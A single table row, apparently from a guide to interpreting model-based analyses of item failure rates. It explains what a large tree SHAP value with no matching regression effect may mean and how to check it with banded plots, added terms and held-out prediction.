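| Only tree SHAP large | The property has a curved effect or interacts with another, or the trees have fitted noise. | Plot the failure rate in bands, add a squared term or a product to the regression, and see whether it predicts held-out items better. |
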